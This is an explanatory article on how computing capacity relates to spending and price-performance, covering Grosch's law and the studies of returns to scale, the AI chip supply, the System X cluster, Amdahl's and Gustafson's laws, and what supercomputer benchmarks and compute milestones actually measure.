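# How computing capacity grows with spending, and what compute milestones measure

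## Computing capacity, price and spending

Computing capacity is the amount of arithmetic that a stated set of machines can do together in one second. It grows when engineers design chips that do more arithmetic for the same money, and when buyers spend more on chips. A computer with ten times the capacity of today's largest may use chips that do ten times as much arithmetic for the same money, or it may use ten times as many of today's chips, so its speed alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from better chips.

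A compute milestone is a stated amount or speed of computation that people consider significant to reach for the first time. For example, supercomputer operators compete to pass round numbers of operations per second. Researchers estimate how much computing the human brain does and ask when hardware will equal it. Lawmakers have set thresholds, such as 10^26 operations, above which the developer of an AI model has extra duties. If a rich enough buyer could have passed a milestone years earlier by ordering more machines, the date it was passed depends on budgets as well as technology.

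### Operations and operations per second

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. By convention, harder operations count as more than one FLOP. Netlib's lecture slide *Terms* counts a division or a square root as four and a logarithm as eight.

FLOP is a count of floating-point operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Lennart Heim's essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* compares the count to a distance, where the travel time depends on the vehicle. Writers often confuse the two because "FLOPs" can be a plural or can mean "per second", so the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs* recommends FLOP and FLOP/s instead.

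The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. One H100 running at its peak for a day (86,400 seconds) does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. At that rate, it would need about 3,200 years to do 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s, all running at peak speed on the same job, would need less than twelve days.

The same amount of work can therefore take very different amounts of time on different machines. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 in two weeks in 2020. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Colossus, a supercomputer that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, could do the same computation in under two hours, a rate more than 150 times higher.

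### Numerical precision

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and more bits hold more digits. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits. A 32-bit number carries about 7 (Our World in Data, *GPU computational performance per dollar*, 2025), and an 8-bit format can distinguish at most 256 values. Many scientific simulations need 64 bits because small rounding errors add up over billions of steps. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, described 16-bit as the industry standard for training and 8-bit as promising.

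A chip can do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, because they need less circuitry and less data movement. An H100, for example, does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A FLOP/s figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its precision, and comparing a 64-bit figure with an 8-bit one doesn't show which chip is faster.

The two fastest machines on the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, show how much numerical precision can affect measured capacity. The ranking's main test, High Performance Linpack, solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the Chinese system LineShine reached 2.198 exaflop/s (2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s) on this test in June 2026, against 1.809 for El Capitan in California. A companion test lets machines do much of the work in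 shorter number formats. LineShine came fourth on that test with 7.92 exaflop/s, while El Capitan had already reached 16.7, Ferreira reported in *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*. LineShine's result was 3.6 times its Linpack result and El Capitan's was more than nine times, so no fixed conversion rate between precisions would have predicted both. TOP500 attributes LineShine's small gain to its processors' lack of dedicated low-precision hardware.

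Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer estimating the computing used to develop an AI model counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends the same rule in its *Issue Brief* because it considers the total number of operations the main driver of what a model can do. The rule is easy to apply, but a developer who switches a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, keeping the same chips equally busy for the same number of hours, roughly doubles the official count without spending more.

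### From one chip to a data centre

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one designed specifically for neural networks, sold with its own fast memory. A server is one computer that holds several such chips. A cluster is a group of servers connected by a fast network so they can share a task. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters, along with their power supply and cooling.

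Since these buildings hold chips of many makes, analysts usually measure their capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates the total for each type of chip by dividing the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

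At roughly 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second for each H100, Colossus 2 has a capacity of 3 × 10^21, well over a thousand times LineShine's score. This ratio doesn't measure their relative speed, because the Colossus 2 figure is for 8-bit arithmetic and LineShine's is for 64-bit. The Colossus 2 figure is also an aggregate capacity, the sum of what many chips could do according to their specifications, whereas LineShine's is a single-system performance, which its operators measured while the whole installation worked on one problem. An aggregate can include machines on different continents that could never share a task.

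The H100-equivalent also leaves out much about the chips themselves. A computer consists of logic, which does the arithmetic, memory, which holds the numbers, and the interconnect, which carries numbers between them. The slowest part limits the computer's speed, but peak operations per second describe only the logic. In November 2026 Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The estimate for agents uses an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

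### Two identities

The link between money and machines fits on one line:

capacity = spending × price-performance

Price-performance is the number of FLOP/s that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys in hardware. The capacity that buyers acquire equals their inflation-adjusted spending multiplied by price-performance. This equation is true by definition, but it helps separate the causes of growth, since any rise in acquired capacity must come from more spending, more FLOP/s per dollar, or both.

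Epoch AI has estimated what the average dollar bought across all the main AI chips on sale. To put different precisions on one scale, it multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. In constant 2025 dollars, the average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 of these bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. A billion dollars therefore bought around 35,000 H100-equivalents at the first date and nearly 90,000 at the second. A buyer in early 2023 could have had the larger quantity too, for 2.5 billion dollars, provided that the chips were available at the going price. (These are prices for chips alone. Servers, networks and buildings cost extra.)

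The computing capacity a budget can buy depends on the ratio of speed to price, so a slower chip can do as well as a faster one. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank IFP, makes this point about export controls. Nvidia's proposed B30A chip was expected to have half the performance of the flagship B300 at half the price, so Chinese buyers could get roughly equivalent capabilities by buying twice as many chips.

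A second identity covers the training of an AI model, the long computation that sets the model's internal numbers, or parameters:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a task uses. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data to arrive from memory, and because some calculations cannot start until others have finished.

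The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives the example of a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. Multiplying the chip-hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is the same whether the developer used 370 chips for 1,000 hours or 3,700 chips for 100 hours.

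The equation can also be used to calculate how long a training run would take from the total computation it requires. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and Erben and colleagues estimate the total at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. They calculate this without information about the chips, by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Meta's chips would take about 67 days to do that much arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, or 134 days at 20 per cent.

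Only some of the terms in this identity can keep growing. Utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a developer at 40 per cent can gain at most a factor of 2.5. Time has a softer limit. Most leading training runs last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues report a belief that runs are unlikely ever to last longer than a year. Anyone who wants a hundred or a thousand times more training compute must therefore get most of it from faster chips or more chips, and at a given price, more chips cost more money.

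### Waiting or paying

Suppose a buyer has a fixed budget and wants ten times the capacity that it buys today. Price-performance has lately grown by about 49 per cent a year, on Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2023. The wait is the number of years t for which

1.49^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 1.49 ≈ 5.8 years

Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for the 49 per cent estimate runs from 36 to 66 per cent a year. The wait for a tenfold increase would be about 7.5 years at the low end and 4.5 years at the high end. A buyer can also combine the two methods by tripling the budget and waiting three years for the remaining factor of 3.3.

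The buyer can instead get the capacity now by multiplying the budget by ten. This works if two conditions hold. First, the price per chip must stay the same when the order is ten times larger, which is doubtful if the order is a large part of what the factories can make. Second, the machines must be able to work together. Ten clusters that cannot share a task have ten times the aggregate capacity of one, but may be no faster on any single problem.

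Where both conditions hold, each tenfold increase in budget lets a buyer reach any given capacity 5.8 years earlier, and a buyer with a hundred times a rival's budget reaches it 11.5 years before the rival. The date on which anyone first reaches a given capacity therefore depends heavily on the largest single budget in the world at the time, which makes the date hard to interpret as a measurement of technology.

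### What a milestone might measure

People might take a compute milestone as a measure of the state of technology, somebody's willingness to pay, or what people can now compute. A milestone can be good evidence about one of these and nearly useless as evidence about another, so a speed record, a machine equal to the brain and a legal threshold each need to be checked against all three.

A falling price for a fixed amount of computing is much better evidence of progress in hardware than a record for size. A tenfold increase in spending could be enough to reach a milestone with no improvement in hardware. But if the same budget would have bought only a tenth as much computing a few years earlier, hardware has improved, and the milestone may be a fair marker of that improvement.

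To test whether a compute milestone reflects willingness to pay, one can hold technology constant and ask what the machine would have cost in earlier years and whether anyone had a reason to buy it. One example is the growth in computing used for AI training between 2012 and 2018. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez's 2018 analysis did not divide this growth between spending and better hardware. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, other writers pointed out that the growth had far exceeded the gains in computing per dollar, so higher spending had to explain it. Such growth shows that companies had come to expect more from large models.

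Buying better chips or more of them can make possible a simulation or training run that was out of reach a year earlier. The machines must be able to finish the task in a useful time, which depends on single-system performance, precision and utilisation, so an aggregate capacity figure is weak evidence of what people can compute. Legal thresholds use training compute as an indicator of both capability and spending. Erben and colleagues list among its advantages that it tracks a model's capabilities and also its cost, which directs regulation towards the developers with the most resources.

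Experts interviewed for Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought that LineShine's record might reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency in computing more than China's standing in AI. The machine's poor result in low-precision arithmetic fits that view, although it can still be the best computer in the world for a 64-bit simulation.

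## What a larger budget buys at one point in time

Suppose two buyers order computers on the same day from the same suppliers, and one has twice the budget of the other. Economists describe how much more capacity the richer buyer gets with an exponent, k:

capacity = A × budget^k

The constant A stands for the technology of the day, and k for the returns to scale. If k is 1, doubling the budget doubles the capacity, and each FLOP/s costs the same as before. If k is 2, doubling the budget quadruples the capacity, so each FLOP/s costs half as much. If k is 0.5, doubling the budget multiplies the capacity by only 1.41, so each FLOP/s costs 41 per cent more.

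The exponent k also determines whether to buy many small machines or one large one. When k is 2, a machine at a tenth of the price has a hundredth of the speed, so ten of them together have only a tenth of the large machine's speed. When k is 1, ten small machines match the large one, at least in total capacity. In the 1950s and 1960s, most evidence suggested that k was near 2, so a buyer who wanted more computing seemed better off with a bigger machine than with a second one.

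### Grosch's law

In 1953 the American computing pioneer Herbert Grosch proposed that making a calculation ten times cheaper requires a machine a hundred times faster, a rule he called Grosch's law. The Shape of Code's blog post *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* reprints the passage. Under this rule, the cost per operation falls as the square root of speed, so the cost of the whole machine, which is speed times cost per operation, rises as the square root of speed. Speed therefore rises as the square of the machine's cost, so k = 2.

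In Grosch's example, a multiplication cost about four cents on a desk calculator, while a large computer did a million an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. The computer was a hundred times cheaper per multiplication. For the law to hold exactly, it also had to be 10,000 times faster, so a clerk at the desk calculator would have had to do 100 multiplications an hour, which is believable.

The original evidence for Grosch's law was thin. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch recalled plotting the law on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950. His points included logarithm tables, desk calculators, punched-card machines and the early electronic computer ENIAC, and some of the costs were wild guesses. The points also mixed the effects of size and technology, because ENIAC owed much of its speed to electronics that no desk calculator had. Grosch conceded that the line kept fitting for decades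 partly because manufacturers used it to set their prices.

### Testing the law on mainframes

A proper test compares machines of different sizes but the same age. Martin Solomon did this in 1966 with five models of IBM's System/360 family. As Sharpe (1969) reports in *The Economics of Computers*, the largest model cost ten times as much to rent as the smallest. It multiplied matrices 86 times as fast, close to the hundredfold gain that Grosch's law predicts. On a commercial task, scanning the fields of a record, it was only 21 times as fast.

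Kenneth Knight collected far more data, on 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963 and then on 111 from 1962 to 1966. His statistical model let the constant A change between periods but held k fixed within each study, which separated technical progress from the effect of size. Allerdice, Carl and Chartrand used published estimates of how long different computers took to do six standard tasks. All these researchers fitted cost as a power of performance, so k is the reciprocal of the exponent Sharpe gives.

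| Study | Machines | k, scientific work | k, data processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon | Five IBM System/360 models | 1.6 to 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Allerdice, Carl and Chartrand | Models first installed in 1964 or later | 2.0 to 3.8 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Knight, first study | Computers of 1950–1962 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Knight, second study | Computers of 1962–1966 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The estimates are all well above 1, but they vary too much to support a law with an exponent of exactly 2. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* refitted Knight's published figures for the earlier period. It got 2.38 for commercial work, fairly close to Knight's 2.18, but 3.56 for scientific work, compared with Knight's 1.92. It could not explain the gap for scientific work. Its separate fits for each year did not come close to Grosch's law.

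The measure of performance can also make economies of scale appear where there are none. Sharpe gives the example of an analyst who defines a computer's power as its memory multiplied by its speed. Two identical computers in one box would then have four times the "power" of one, at twice the price. Knight's formula was less extreme, because for scientific work it used roughly the square root of memory. But if the box were counted as having twice the memory and twice the speed, power would still rise 2.8 times for twice the money, giving a k of 1.5 just from adding a second copy. Sharpe adds that the higher score could be correct if the two computers were properly interconnected, since a problem too big for either memory might then fit.

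Sharpe also notes that all these studies used prices or rents, which depend on what customers will pay as well as on what a machine costs to make. This matters little to a buyer, who pays the price whatever its cause, but it matters more for prediction, because a rival manufacturer with a different pricing policy could make such a regularity disappear.

Even in Knight's data, the largest machines did not follow the rule. IBM's Stretch, Univac's LARC and the computers of the American air-defence system SAGE set records for absolute power, but had a worse ratio of cost to performance than smaller machines. Two computers of the most economical size would supply the same total power as one giant computer for less money. Sharpe explains that a buyer might still choose the giant because some jobs consist of steps that must be done in order. Adding a second machine doesn't speed up such a job, but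 a machine that is twice as fast finishes it in half the time.

### The dispute over constant returns

By the late 1970s a buyer could choose among mainframes, minicomputers and the first microcomputers, and a single curve of performance against price fitted them badly. *Price/performance patterns of U. S. computer systems* (1979) concluded that measures such as Grosch's law were too simple to mean anything. It found a stable market with predictable prices for large general-purpose computers and an unstable market for small business systems.

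Phillip Ein-Dor tried to defend the law in *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985). He sorted computers into groups by size and power and found that the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. A firm that replaced its mainframe with one at twice the price might still get four times the power, but a firm that moved from a minicomputer to a mainframe at ten times the price could not count on a hundred times the power. In a reply, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"* (1986), Kang and colleagues found that k differed from class to class and that the law no longer applied to minicomputers.

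Haim Mendelson went further, concluding in *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) that computing had constant returns to scale (k = 1). According to Bakos and Kemerer (1992), in *Recent Applications of Economic Theory in Information Technology Research*, he examined the same data as Ein-Dor and Kang and colleagues. A model with constant returns and random noise explained the data equally well.

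Random variation in speed can produce Ein-Dor's pattern by itself. Suppose k is really 1, but some computers are faster than others at the same price. An analyst then fits price as a function of speed, as Knight did, within a class of computers that cost roughly the same. If the random variation in speed is as large as the variation due to size (both measured as variances of logarithms), the fitted exponent falls from 1 to 0.5, and its reciprocal, the apparent k, rises to 2. Across all the classes together, sizes vary so widely that the random variation hardly matters, and k comes out near 1.

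A letter writer in the same journal's *ACM forum* (1988) accused Mendelson of circular reasoning for postulating a "true model" with constant returns and then presenting constant returns as a finding. The complaint is fair in that a simulation that assumes k = 1 cannot prove that k is 1. But the simulation can still show that Ein-Dor's data did not require economies of scale, which was enough to remove the data as support for Grosch's law. Mendelson claimed more than this when he stated flatly that computing has no economies of scale. *Some new results in testing for economies of scale in computing* (1992) later fitted another type of model to the 1985 data and found that it was also consistent with the data, so the sample was evidently too noisy to settle the question.

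Bakos and Kemerer note that the growing use of small, decentralised computers also fitted constant returns better. If k had been 2 across the whole range, a small computer would have been a very expensive way to do arithmetic. Grosch replied to this kind of argument in Computerwoche that enthusiasts were counting only the price of the bare machine. Once the owner had added disks, memory, printers and software to keep a cheap processor busy, the system cost a good deal more, and in his view the law applied again. He was right to compare the prices of whole systems, but this alone doesn't show that large systems are cheaper per operation.

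The argument stopped applying in the early 1990s, when computers built on microprocessors (a whole processor on one chip) displaced mainframes and minicomputers. Sharpe had foreseen part of the reason in 1969. He expected that a new integrated circuit design would be expensive to start producing but that each further copy would cost little, so manufacturers would make a few standard designs in large numbers. The economies of scale then come from the length of the production run, so someone who buys a single computer benefits almost as much as someone who buys a thousand, and k is close to 1 for both.

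### System X

In 2003 Virginia Tech, an American university, built a supercomputer from 1,100 ordinary desktop computers. They were Apple Power Mac G5s with two processors each, connected through a fast network called InfiniBand. The project took three months and cost $5.2 million, according to the trade magazine GCN (2004). The cluster, known as System X, reached 10.28 teraflop/s (1.028 × 10^13 FLOP/s) on the 64-bit Linpack test and ranked third in the world on the November 2003 TOP500 list. It reached 12.25 teraflop/s, the figure some accounts give, after the university upgraded it with Apple servers in 2004.

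The cost per machine and per unit of speed follow directly:

$5,200,000 / 1,100 machines ≈ $4,730 per machine

$5,200,000 / 10,280 gigaflop/s ≈ $506 per gigaflop/s

Each Power Mac contributed about 9.3 gigaflop/s to the result, out of a theoretical peak of 16. The cost is less certain, but The Vindicator's *Super bargain* (2003) put it at about $7 million for the whole system, which would be $6,360 per machine and $680 per gigaflop/s.

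The Virginia Tech cluster was very cheap on either figure. The fastest computer of the time, Japan's Earth Simulator, had cost at least $250 million, according to The Vindicator, and ran at 35.9 teraflop/s, according to The Register (2003). That is about $7,000 per gigaflop/s, ten to fourteen times as much as Virginia Tech paid. R&D World's *Virginia Tech Builds 10 TeraFlop Computer* (2003) put the cluster at less than a tenth of the average cost of comparable systems. That claim came from an announcement by Mellanox, whose network technology the cluster used, but the comparison with the Earth Simulator supports it.

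Under Grosch's law, the Earth Simulator, which cost 48 times as much as System X, should have been about 2,300 times as fast, but it was only 3.5 times as fast. The comparison is an imperfect measurement of k because the Earth Simulator was older and had custom processors designed for large scientific simulations, on which a cluster of desktop computers might do much worse than on Linpack. It does show that by 2003 a buyer no longer needed a giant purpose-built machine to get cheap arithmetic.

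At Virginia Tech's price per gigaflop/s, matching the Earth Simulator, the world's fastest computer in 2003, on Linpack would have taken about 3,840 Power Macs and $18 million. This assumes that a network could have kept that many machines working together as efficiently as it did with 1,100. If it could, a university with $18 million might have matched the Earth Simulator that year without waiting for a better chip.

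### Orders that move the price

An order for a million AI chips affects the market for them, whereas an order for 1,100 desktop computers has almost no effect on theirs. To make finished AI chips, suppliers need processor chips, stacks of fast memory, and packaging lines that join the two. Whichever of these is scarcest limits how many finished chips they can deliver in a quarter. The buyer also needs enough electricity to run the chips. Factories and power lines take years to build, so in the short run extra demand partly raises prices instead of output.

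Economists measure the response of supply by its elasticity, ε, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1 per cent. If ε is constant, the price is proportional to quantity^(1/ε). Total spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to quantity^(1 + 1/ε). Turning this round gives the exponent for all buyers together:

k = ε / (1 + ε)

If ε is 4, k is 0.8, and the whole industry gets 1.74 times as many chips when it doubles its spending. If ε is 1, k is 0.5, and it gets 1.41 times as many. If factories are already at their limit, ε is 0, and the extra money only raises the price.

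A single buyer moves the price less. If a buyer with a share s of the market increases its order by 1 per cent, total demand rises by s × 1 per cent. If the other buyers' orders stay the same, k = 1/(1 + s/ε) for small changes. With ε at 1, a buyer with 1 per cent of the market has a k of 0.99, while one with 30 per cent has a k of 0.77. In practice, some other buyers would cut their orders as the price rose, leaving more chips for the large buyer. Its k would then be closer to 1, but part of its new capacity would come from its rivals and would not add to the world's total.

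These limits were relevant in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November that demand still exceeded supply. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter, equivalent to about 2 million H100s. Filling a second data centre the size of Colossus 2 would have taken three-quarters of those shipments.

Excess demand also suggests that prices haven't risen enough to bring demand in line with supply. If a seller keeps its price steady and runs a waiting list, a buyer who spends more may get the additional chips later and none of them this quarter. The buyer's k for that quarter is then zero, even though the list price implies that it is 1. Chip prices alone can therefore understate how hard it is to expand quickly.

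Supply can still grow fast within a year. Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs in the third quarter than in the second, and their total computing power grew even more, doubling, because more of them were of a newer, faster type. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter by all makers has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A buyer who can spread a large order over two years therefore has a higher k than one who needs everything by the next quarter. Over longer periods, large orders may lower prices by paying for new factories and giving manufacturers experience.

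### Discounts and custom chips

Large buyers also have advantages that raise k. The Shape of Code attributes the economies of scale in today's large systems to bulk discounts and to fixed costs spread over many machines. Discounts raise k only slightly. A buyer who spends ten times as much and gets 10 per cent off receives 11.1 times as many chips, which gives a k of 1.05. Even a 30 per cent discount would raise k only to about 1.15.

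A company can make a much larger difference by designing its own chip. Suppose that a chip costs $30,000 on the open market, and that the company could have an equally fast one made for $10,000 after spending $500 million on the design. (These numbers are invented.) With a budget of $750 million, the company gets 25,000 chips either way. With $1.5 billion, it could buy 50,000 chips on the market, or pay for the design and have 100,000 made. Doubling the budget therefore quadruples the capacity, as in Grosch's law. The effect fades as the design cost becomes a small part of the total. With $3 billion, the company gets 250,000 chips, which is 2.5 times as many for twice the money, so k falls to 1.3.

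Only buyers with very large budgets can design their own chips, and doing so works best when factories have spare capacity. A company that does this avoids the chip seller's profit margin, but it still needs manufacturing, memory and packaging from outside suppliers. Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs both use stacked high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make. When that memory is the scarcest part, making one more TPU can leave one fewer GPU for other buyers.

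## When many computers can work as one

A buyer who orders ten times as many chips gets ten times the total capacity, but a single task may run only a little faster. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) puts the combined Linpack score of the 500 machines on the November 2026 TOP500 list at 19.57 exaflop/s. This is nearly nine times the score of the fastest machine, LineShine, but nobody can run one simulation at that combined speed.

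### Independent and connected tasks

The work of serving a chatbot's users can be split into independent parts. Each request needs one copy of the model, which runs on one server or a small group of servers, and the copies never have to exchange results. A company that doubles its servers can answer about twice as many people at once, but each answer doesn't arrive any sooner because the extra servers are working on other people's requests. Protein simulations also split into parts that need little communication, so Folding@home can spread them over volunteers' home computers.

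A training run is a long series of steps, and each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced. If 10,000 chips share a step, they must combine their results before any can begin the next, so one slow chip or connection delays them all. Many scientific simulations have a similar structure. In a weather model, each processor calculates one patch of the atmosphere and then needs the new values at the edges of the neighbouring patches.

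Supercomputer operators call a machine for single huge tasks a capability system, and a machine for many smaller tasks a capacity system. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that in November 2026 TOP500 suggested growth had shifted "from capability systems to capacity systems" as AI companies built enormous data centres. The term "capacity system" fits data centres used to answer users' requests better than those used to train models, because the chips in a training run must work together on a single task.

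Parallel efficiency measures how well many machines work together on one task. It is the speed-up from using N machines instead of one, divided by N. If 1,000 machines finish a task 500 times as fast as one machine, the speed-up is 500 and the parallel efficiency is 50 per cent.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a task takes 1,000 hours on one machine. One of those hours is serial work, which a single machine must do while the others wait. Any number of machines can share the other 999 hours. With N machines, the task then takes 1 + 999/N hours. A thousand machines finish in just under two hours, which is 500 times as fast as one machine. Ten thousand machines finish in 1.1 hours, 909 times as fast. The task will take more than an hour however many machines the owner adds.

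More generally, let s be the serial share of the work, which is 0.1 per cent here. If one machine takes a time T, then N machines take sT for the serial part and (1 − s)T/N for the rest. Dividing T by the sum gives

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/s. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 (Gustafson, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, 1988). It became a standard reason for doubting that machines with thousands of processors would be useful.

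In the example, parallel efficiency falls from 50 per cent with 1,000 machines to 9 per cent with 10,000. At a constant price per machine, the larger system costs ten times as much but is only 1.8 times as fast, so the exponent k, which relates capacity to budget, is 0.26 for this task. Real machines can do even worse, since the formula leaves out the time they spend exchanging data and any uneven division of the work.

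### Larger machines, larger problems

John Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had a machine with 1,024 processors. They used it to calculate the stress in a beam, the movement of surface waves and an unstable fluid flow. Gustafson put the serial share of these programs at 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of about 110 to 200 for that range, but the group reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

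Gustafson's explanation was that people rarely use a bigger machine to run the same problem. They choose a finer grid or a longer simulation, which adds a lot of parallel work and little serial work. He therefore started from the time that the large machine takes. If it spends a share s′ of that time on serial work, a single processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N times as long to solve the same enlarged problem, so

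speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′)N

With s′ at 0.1 per cent, 10,000 machines have a speed-up of 9,990, compared with 909 in Amdahl's example.

The two formulas are consistent, but s and s′ are shares of different totals. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* gives the example of ten processors that spend 60 per cent of their running time on serial work. Putting 0.6 into Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of 1.6, while Gustafson's gives 4.6. But a single processor would need 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.6 units of time for the same job, and the serial part would be 13 per cent of that. Putting 0.13 into Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6. The relevant calculation depends on whether the buyer wants to solve the same problem sooner or a larger problem in the same time.

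Enlarging the problem also helps some programs more than others. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a NASA report, explains that if each processor communicates only with its immediate neighbours, the fraction of time spent communicating stays constant as the machine grows. Programs in which every processor needs results from all the others don't have this advantage. The report also distinguishes the amount of work from the size of the problem, because in many scientific problems the work grows faster. Solving n linear equations by the usual method takes about ⅔n³ operations, so a machine that does 1,000 times the work can solve only ten times as many equations.

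### When imperfect scaling is worth the money

A speed-up well below N can still be a good purchase. Wood and Hill (1995), in *Cost-Effective Parallel Computing*, compare it with what they call the costup, the price of the parallel machine divided by the price of a machine with one processor. The parallel machine gives more speed per dollar whenever

speed-up > costup

The costup can be much smaller than N if the processors share an expensive memory. In an invented example, each processor costs $20,000, and the memory and the rest of the computer cost $80,000. A machine with one processor then costs $100,000 and a machine with eight costs $240,000, so the costup is 2.4. If the eight processors are three times as fast as one, their parallel efficiency is only 38 per cent, but the machine still gives 25 per cent more speed per dollar than the one-processor machine.

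Wood and Hill used 1994 prices from the manufacturer Silicon Graphics to show that real costups could be far below N for machines with hundreds of megabytes of memory. They counted only hardware because they knew of no uncontroversial way to measure software costs. Writing a parallel program can take much more effort than writing an ordinary one, so the true costup could be higher.

Each server in a modern cluster has its own memory, so the costup is close to N and a speed-up below N makes each result more expensive. The thousand machines in the Amdahl example cost about twice as much per result as one machine would, but they finish in two hours instead of six weeks. For a weather forecast or a new AI product, the time saved may be worth far more than the extra cost.

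### Three supercomputer benchmarks

High Performance Linpack (HPL), the TOP500's main test, does a lot of arithmetic on each number it reads. It solves n equations, whose coefficients form a matrix with n² entries. This takes about ⅔n³ operations, or ⅔n per entry. Tuolumne, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, solved 8,294,400 equations for its score, according to TOP500, which works out to about 5.5 million operations per entry. A chip can load a block of the matrix and work on it for a long time before it needs more data, so HPL mostly tests the speed of the arithmetic.

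The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test (HPCG) also solves linear equations, but nearly all their coefficients are zero, as in a simulation where each point affects only the points around it. The program repeatedly improves an approximate solution, each time reading the coefficients from memory and doing little more than one multiplication and one addition with each. Memory speed therefore matters much more than arithmetic speed. HPE (2025), which built El Capitan, describes HPCG as a measure of performance on scientific applications.

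HPL-MxP, the test that allows shorter number formats, works in two stages (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2026, *HPL-MxP benchmark*). The machine first factorises the matrix in low precision, which takes most of the computation and gives a rough solution. It then checks the solution against the original equations at higher precision and uses the error to correct it, repeating this until the answer is accurate enough.

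El Capitan reaches 17.41 petaflop/s on HPCG, about 1 per cent of its HPL score, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). The older Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has only a quarter of El Capitan's HPL speed but 92 per cent of its HPCG speed. El Capitan's lead on the main list is therefore a poor guide to how the two machines compare on simulations that resemble HPCG.

### El Capitan and Tuolumne

The ideal way to measure how efficiency changes with size would be to build the same computer in several sizes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) has come close. It describes Tuolumne as an unclassified sibling of El Capitan with the same architecture, and its small machine rzAdams uses the same chips and network. So does HPC7, which belongs to the Italian energy company Eni. The figures below come from TOP500 (2026) and its pages on the individual machines. The last column divides the HPL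 score by the theoretical peak, which is the same per core for all four machines.

| Machine | Cores | HPL score, petaflop/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| rzAdams | 129,024 | 24.4 | 76% |
| Tuolumne | 1,161,216 | 208.1 | 72% |
| HPC7 | 3,461,472 | 571.5 | 66% |
| El Capitan | 11,340,000 | 1,809 | 64% |

El Capitan has 9.8 times as many cores as Tuolumne and is 8.7 times as fast, so its speed per core is 89 per cent of Tuolumne's. Across the whole table, the number of cores grows by a factor of 88 and the speed by a factor of 74. If the price per core were the same for all four machines, k would be about 0.96, so very little of a larger budget would be lost to imperfect coordination between cores.

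These speed-ups are the kind Gustafson described, because operators choose a bigger set of equations for a bigger machine. Tuolumne solved three times as many equations as the number listed for rzAdams in the TOP500, which required 27 times the arithmetic. Tuolumne ran 8.5 times as fast, so it took about half an hour, compared with ten minutes for rzAdams. If both had solved the smaller problem, Tuolumne's advantage would probably have been smaller.

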